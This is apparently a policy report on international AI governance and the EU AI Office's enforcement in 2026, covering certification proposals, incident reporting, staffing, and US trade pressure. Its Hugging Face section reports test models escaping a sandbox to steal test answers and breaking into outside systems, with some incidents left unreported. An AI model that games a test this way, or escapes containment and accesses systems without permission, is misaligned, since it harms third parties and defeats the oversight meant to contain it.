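That may suit many governments better than the Western proposals. A country with no AI industry gains only indirectly from inspections in California, but it could use cheap models, computing power and trained engineers immediately. The Call for Control mentions that countries have unequal access to AI's benefits, but offers little beyond expertise and evaluations to change this. If the EU wants African and Asian governments to support a verification body, it will probably have to pay for some of what they want from China's body.

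### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed a design with much stronger incentives. An international organisation would set minimum standards for how countries regulate civilian AI, audit each country's laws and enforcement, and certify the countries that met the standards. Inspecting companies would remain the job of national regulators.

Certification would matter because members would write it into their trade laws. They would refuse to import products from uncertified countries if the products contained AI or their supply chains used it. They could also refuse to export advanced chips and other inputs to those countries. Aviation has a milder version of this. ICAO audits national aviation authorities, and if a country's oversight falls short of ICAO's standards, the United States stops that country's airlines from adding new US routes.

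The pressure to join grows with the number of members. Suppose that meeting the standard would cost a country's AI companies €300 million a year, and that they make 20 cents of profit on each euro of exports. If certified countries buy €1 billion of these exports a year, staying out costs the companies €200 million in lost profit, so the country won't join. If new members raise that to €2 billion, staying out costs €400 million and joining becomes cheaper, but it is hard to recruit enough members to reach that point.

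Like an adequacy decision, a certificate would give countries a commercial reward for having good rules. The Commission has long judged foreign privacy laws, but its justice department does that work, not the AI Office.

Border enforcement is the weakest part of the design. Customs officers can check where a car came from but not whether its engineers used an uncertified model to design the brakes. Anyone can download an open model from a country that has no certificate. Countries could also challenge the trade bans under World Trade Organization rules, which limit discrimination between trading partners.

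For the EU, however, the main difficulty is the United States. If the United States refused to be audited, European members would have to either ban most of the world's best models, which would hurt those members first, or admit that the certificate was optional. They couldn't use the AI Act for such a ban, because it applies to providers and their models and has no test of the home country's laws. The design might work if the United States joined, and Chinese developers would then have a strong reason to want certification too.

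### The designs compared by function

| Proposal | Setting standards | Verifying | Convening states | Warning of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | Yes, first through governments, then a new institution | The institution would "enable" it | When AI crosses capability thresholds | Shared reports of serious incidents |
| Technology Stability Board | Not specified | Evaluations of models before release | Likely, if it follows the FSB | Carney wants lessons shared, but hasn't said who would do it |
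| UN panel and Dialogue | No | No | Annual meeting of all UN members | General evidence on risks, no alerts |
| Guterres's framework | Yes | Independent oversight | Not specified | Not specified |
| China's organisation | Coordinates them | No | Yes | Not a main purpose |
| Certification | Minimum for national regulators | Audits of countries | Only to run the scheme | No |

Most of these proposals could coexist. The UN panel could supply the evidence, a small board could handle verification and incidents, and China's organisation could offer training. Verification is the hardest gap to fill, because no one who proposes it has specified who would get access to an American or Chinese developer's unreleased models, or on what authority.

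### What the EU did in 2026

The EU entered the year's debates cautiously. Roberto Viola, who heads the Commission department that includes the AI Office, delivered the European Union's statement *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) in Geneva in July on behalf of the EU and its member states. The statement backed the scientific panel, called its full independence critical, and said the EU was ready to share its experience of regulating AI and to learn from others. It stressed timely information-sharing between countries but didn't propose a new institution.

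By September, Commission President von der Leyen was more ambitious. In her State of the Union speech on the 16th, she called for pacing the development of frontier models and promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, Britain and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). The Call for Control followed five days later. The AI Act would do little to help with pacing because it barely applies to models still in development.

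European leaders also want Europe to develop more of its own AI. In November they met in Dublin with Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who has long warned about the technology's dangers. They discussed how to build up Europe's AI industry and develop AI responsibly (Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry while tackling risks* (2026)). These aims are partly compatible, but foreign governments may reasonably ask whether Europe would accept slower AI development at Mistral too.

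The American midterm elections that month encouraged the EU to try again. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, helped by voters' worries about AI and data centres. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the EU now hopes a weakened Trump will make a global pact more likely. Von der Leyen said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global governance, though it would take time. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the EU was pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

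Of these, the G20 looks the most promising for a new board. Britain plans to make AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027, with shared principles and standards as a goal. The G20 also created the FSB, which sets a precedent for a similar AI body. The G7 is a less likely place for a breakthrough because the United States will chair it in 2027. At the UN, the EU can support Guterres's framework, but a body that needed broad agreement there would have whatever limits the United States and China insisted on.

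### Who acts for the EU

None of these speeches and signatures came from the AI Office. The Commission President makes political commitments, and Virkkunen speaks for the Commission on technology. The diplomatic service helps member states agree on common positions at the UN, where they have the votes. France, Germany and Italy also have their own seats in the G7 and G20.

The Office's work is narrower. In November it briefed the AI Act's Advisory Forum, a group of outside organisations, on its enforcement and recent AI developments, including incidents and the automation of AI research. According to Uuk, the Commission also sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their recent safety incidents, asking how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to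 monitor.

Eight member states signed the Call for Control and 19 didn't, while France signed in Paris without the Commission. Because of this division, a government that wants to know what the EU would contribute to a Technology Stability Board could get different answers from Paris, Berlin and Brussels. The Office can't settle the division, but it can bring expertise and legal powers that the diplomats don't have.

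### What the AI Office could supply from the start

The Office's strongest powers are in verification, but it has the fewest results there. The AI Act doesn't require it to approve models before release, and the open letter to EU leaders pointed out that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves. The letter called for the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Until the EU has that capacity, the Office would contribute most by providing legal access for foreign testers, such as those from Britain's or Singapore's institutes.

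The EU could offer its Code of Practice as a first draft of international standards. Most of the leading Western developers have already signed the Code's safety chapter, so a board would be starting from something companies accept. Other governments would want changes, and unless the EU were willing to make them in its own Code, it would only be promoting European rules in a new forum.

The Office could also help decide when to convene governments. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model has passed, or will pass, the Act's computing threshold. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so this notice can arrive before the model is finished. Dozens of models have already passed the threshold, so passing it is not a useful warning by itself. But signatories of the Code must also estimate when they will develop a model that exceeds the highest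 risk level their models have reached. Together, these estimates would show roughly when several developers expected to reach a dangerous ability. The EU's panel of scientific experts, which is separate from the UN's, can also send the Office formal alerts about systemic risks. Its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, co-authored the certification proposal. Von der Leyen or national leaders would still have to call the meeting.

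The Office could provide incident warnings sooner than any other function, because it already collects the reports. Under the Code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. An attack carried out by AI might be over within hours, so these reports would rarely stop one in progress, but they could help a developer or government elsewhere fix the same weakness before another model exploited it.

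In 2025 the FSB published a common format for financial firms to report cyberattacks and other operational failures, which national authorities can adopt in whole or in part. The Office could draft a similar format for AI with Canada, Japan and Britain without waiting for a treaty. Sharing the reports themselves would first require confidentiality agreements, so the Office could begin with summaries that leave out the developer's name and technical secrets. These summaries would cover much of what Carney asked for in Shenzhen, and governments could receive them without accepting inspectors.

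## Weak enforcement at home and opposition from Washington

The AI Office can share incident reports only if developers file them, and they don't always do so. In September 2026 a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had sent no formal report on one of its security incidents, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. If the Office can't get full information from a company that signed the Code of Practice, other governments have less reason to rely on the reports it shares.

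Weak enforcement also makes companies less likely to change their behaviour. Suppose meeting a duty costs a developer €50 million a year, and ignoring it risks a fine of €900 million (3% of its €30 billion turnover). A company that cares only about money would comply if it thought the yearly chance of a fine was above about 6%. If it thinks the Office is too busy or too cautious to fine anyone, it won't comply in Europe, let alone worldwide.

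Foreign regulators want to copy rules that work, and they need evidence to tell which ones do. Tech Policy Press's *The EU's Real AI Leverage* argues that the EU's influence comes from the evidence the Act makes developers produce, such as test results, technical files and incident reports. Regulators elsewhere could use much of this evidence, but the Office first has to obtain it and check that it is reliable.

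### A safety unit of about 40 people

Before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff. Just over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Dozens of models have passed the Act's computing threshold, so the unit has perhaps one employee per model.

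Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025 and a budget of about £66 million a year, although it can't compel a developer to do anything. The American institute has been much smaller. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, under its earlier name. American companies still have a strong reason to cooperate with it, because it is part of a government that can block their exports.

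The Office can also ask for outside help. In June 2026 the European Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to advise on matters such as systemic risks and how to evaluate models, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most of them work at universities. They can help the Office interpret a difficult result, but they can't replace full-time staff who spend weeks testing a model.

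The EU also used the Digital Omnibus to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*, six days before most of those rules would have begun to apply. In a summary of a New York Times investigation, Uuk reported that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act and that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement. The newspaper concluded that a law once praised as a blueprint had become a cautionary tale.

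Some of the criticism comes from the Commission's own allies. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's party, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods were too slow for AI.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off from outside systems. The models worked out that the test answers were on Hugging Face, according to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*. Instead of solving the task, they got out of the sandbox and broke into the platform.

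Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Anthropic then disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

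The Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI's announcement. The larger problem is that the Act exempts "research, testing and development" of models not yet on the market. MLex (2026) notes that this exemption explicitly excludes real-world testing, but that nobody is sure how it applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test.

OpenAI could argue that it was running an internal test, which the exemption protects. The Commission could reply that the test stopped being internal when the models attacked another company's servers. But the Act defines real-world testing as a trial conducted to gather data, and OpenAI did not plan to test its models on Hugging Face.

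The Commission has a better argument if GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, because OpenAI's duty to assess and reduce risks would then have covered the model's development too. The Commission could argue that OpenAI failed to assess the risk of testing the model in an insecure sandbox. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument wouldn't work against a developer whose only escaped model was unreleased.

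The Act's reporting rules have a similar gap. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) concluded that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but may not require developers to report future ones. OpenAI did report the incident to the AI Office, although Benifei's complaint about the blog post suggests that it did so after announcing the incident publicly.

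### Five months of questions

The Office first used its new powers in late August, when it asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing the models. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get and how developers monitor the use of released models. Separately, it questioned more than 30 companies about copyright (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Virkkunen said the safety questions hadn't gone to every provider because the Commission was already talking closely with some.

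OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on models escaping control, how well developers can monitor models, and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. The Commission sent the two companies more questions in November.

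By early December the Commission was still assessing their answers. Stanciuc reports that it may open formal proceedings that month or in January, but a Commission spokesperson said that so far it had "only sent requests for information", the lowest step in the Act's sequence of powers.

The Office began reasonably quickly, but it could take much longer to reach a decision. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. If the AI cases take as long, a developer could release several new models before it learns whether its old sandbox was legal.

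The unreported incident may be more worrying than the slow pace. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May, and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim. OpenAI also hadn't reported another case in which its agents turned a German-language website into a makeshift discussion forum.

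The Act requires reports of "serious incidents" but doesn't make entirely clear how serious an incident must be. OpenAI may have read the duty narrowly. The Office could fix part of this without new legislation by publishing examples of what developers must report, including any escape from a test environment that reaches someone else's computers. Covering escapes by unreleased models would probably require an amendment, which some lawmakers are already discussing.

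### Trade threats over digital rules

The Trump administration opposes international AI regulation because it thinks such rules would hold back innovation. According to Uuk, Virkkunen acknowledged this in the autumn but argued that good regulation creates the trust that new technology needs. President Trump had dismissed the existential risks of AI as a "hoax". By November he accepted that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg (November 2026) reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

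The administration has also threatened the EU over its existing digital rules. In August 2025 Trump said that countries whose digital taxes and regulations harmed American companies could face tariffs and limits on chip exports. That November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Within three weeks, the US Trade Representative threatened restrictions on European service companies, naming Mistral as a possible target, and the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who championed the law, from entering the United States. A fine under the AI Act could be several times larger, so the Commission has good reason to expect retaliation if it fines OpenAI or Anthropic. It may still go ahead, since it fined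 X despite months of similar threats.

Europe has its own reasons for caution besides American pressure. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. The technical standards were also late, which gave the EU a practical reason to postpone the high-risk rules.

### Pax Silica

The United States leads its own AI alliance, Pax Silica, which is meant to secure the supply of chips and other things that AI needs. The EU joined in June 2026, and several other new members brought the total to 24, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. Britain, Japan, South Korea and India also belong. The founding declaration isn't legally binding, but France described the project as an attempt to "colonize Europe".

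In November Washington tried to turn the alliance into a wider economic security pact. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU countries objected to the pact because they found its terms vague and thought it might limit their freedom to regulate. They also disagreed with the United States over the use of the word "superintelligence".

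The alliance could weaken the EU's diplomacy even if it never mentions the AI Act. Germany, the Netherlands, Australia and Kazakhstan have joined it and signed the Call for Control, an appeal for a new international institution on AI. If the two projects conflict, these governments would have to weigh a possible future inspectorate against the chips they need now. But a group that tracks advanced chips would help verify an AI agreement if Washington ever wanted one.

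### What Washington controls itself

The US government itself intervened in the release of AI models in 2026. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before their release. On 12 June the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) called the result licensing in practice.

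This is stricter in one respect than the AI Act, which doesn't require approval before a model is released. Washington evidently accepts government control over AI models when it holds that control, and objects mainly to foreigners setting the terms.

European and American regulators have some room to cooperate on testing, because American officials now also want to know what a model can do before its public release. But European regulators can't rely on checks they know nothing about, and in early November the administration was refusing to release information on its framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026). The American system also runs on informal requests, so it could change whenever the president's priorities do.

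### Drezner's case that the largest powers decide

Daniel Drezner, an American political scientist, argued in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) that effective global rules depend on agreement among the great powers. He defined these as the governments with the largest and most diverse home markets, which at the time meant the United States and the EU. Each compares the benefits of a common rule with the burden of changing its own laws. If they agree, smaller countries mostly follow, because they need access to those markets.

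If the great powers disagree, each looks for allies, and the world ends up with rival standards. This happened with genetically modified food, which the EU restricts much more than the United States does. Governments may also sign what Drezner called "sham standards", which look global but aren't enforced by anyone. In this view, international organisations and campaign groups can affect the details of a rule but can't make up for a disagreement between Washington and Brussels.

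The bank capital rules fit Drezner's argument well, since they spread after the United States, Britain and Japan had settled their differences. Airline emissions fit too, because the EU couldn't win over the United States and China and got a global scheme that costs airlines very little. Tax reporting fits less well. More than a hundred countries exchange bank data under a system the United States never joined, although American law had already forced their banks to do much of the preparation. Nuclear safeguards support Drezner's view that great powers matter, but not his view that their power comes from their markets. The safeguards advanced once the Soviet Union backed them in 1963, and its market had little to do with that.

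The EU's market is large enough to make it a great power, and no rule could be fully global without it. But the United States and China are the great powers in control over frontier models, and the EU is mostly a customer. Drezner's theory would then predict rival standards for AI for now, with the AI Act as one of them. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could end that rivalry without giving the EU much say in the result.

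### Holding a place until politics change

Data protection is the best reason to doubt that a regional rule needs the great powers' agreement to spread. The United States has no general federal privacy law, yet dozens of countries have borrowed from the GDPR. Drezner could fairly call this one side of a rivalry, but the borrowed laws have given people in those countries new rights.

A regional rule can also be ready when an agreement becomes possible, as Euratom's inspections were when the NPT negotiations began. The AI Office could prepare by keeping comparable records of tests and incidents. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the EU already hopes the 2026 midterms have improved its chances. California and New York have also passed frontier AI laws without waiting for the White House.

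A regional rule can shape global rules only if it stays in force, which the EU's long-suspended charge on flights to other continents did not. The duties for general-purpose models meet this condition better than the high-risk duties, which the EU postponed.

But waiting is riskier with AI than with aviation. Frontier developers will probably release several generations of models before 2029, and test methods from 2026 may be useless by then. EUalive's *Winning the AI race while protecting our rights*, an opinion article by three researchers at the Center for the Study of Democracy, cites a count of more than twenty incidents in 2026 in which models escaped control. The EU may eventually get better partners in Washington, but it needs to deal with these incidents before then.

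### Whether Europe should build AI first

Some critics think the EU should build powerful AI before regulating it. According to figures that EUalive cites, American developers released 50 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese developers 30 and European developers two. After von der Leyen called in September for pacing AI development, sceptics pointed out that most leading developers are outside Europe (Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026)).

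*Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario by a group of AI experts, makes a more vivid case for building. It follows an EU official who can't persuade her superiors to invest faster, and ends with the Union close to falling apart. Caudron points out in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* that the scenario came out on 11 June 2026, one day before Europeans lost access to Anthropic's latest models.

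Caudron, a Belgian consultant, replied that Europe needs useful models more than the most powerful ones, and should concentrate on using AI. EUalive similarly expects AI's value to depend mostly on how well hospitals, courts and banks use it. These are good reasons not to spend everything on a race for the largest model. Caudron also argues that no superpower could risk using its AI lead as a weapon, but this is less convincing because Washington had just shown how easily it could withhold models from its allies.

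The critics are right that a strong European developer would give the EU more leverage, because a threat to close the market would be more believable. The Office could also learn from a frontier laboratory nearby. But governments would want to protect that developer, and Mistral has already asked for a pause in the Act.

Weaker rules for the most capable models would do little to create such a company, because these rules apply to few developers, nearly all of them foreign, and Europe mainly lacks computing power and capital. The EU can both pay for data centres and hire more people for the AI Office. Doubling the safety unit would take about 40 more staff, whose cost would be tiny next to the €200 billion the EU hopes to mobilise for AI investment.
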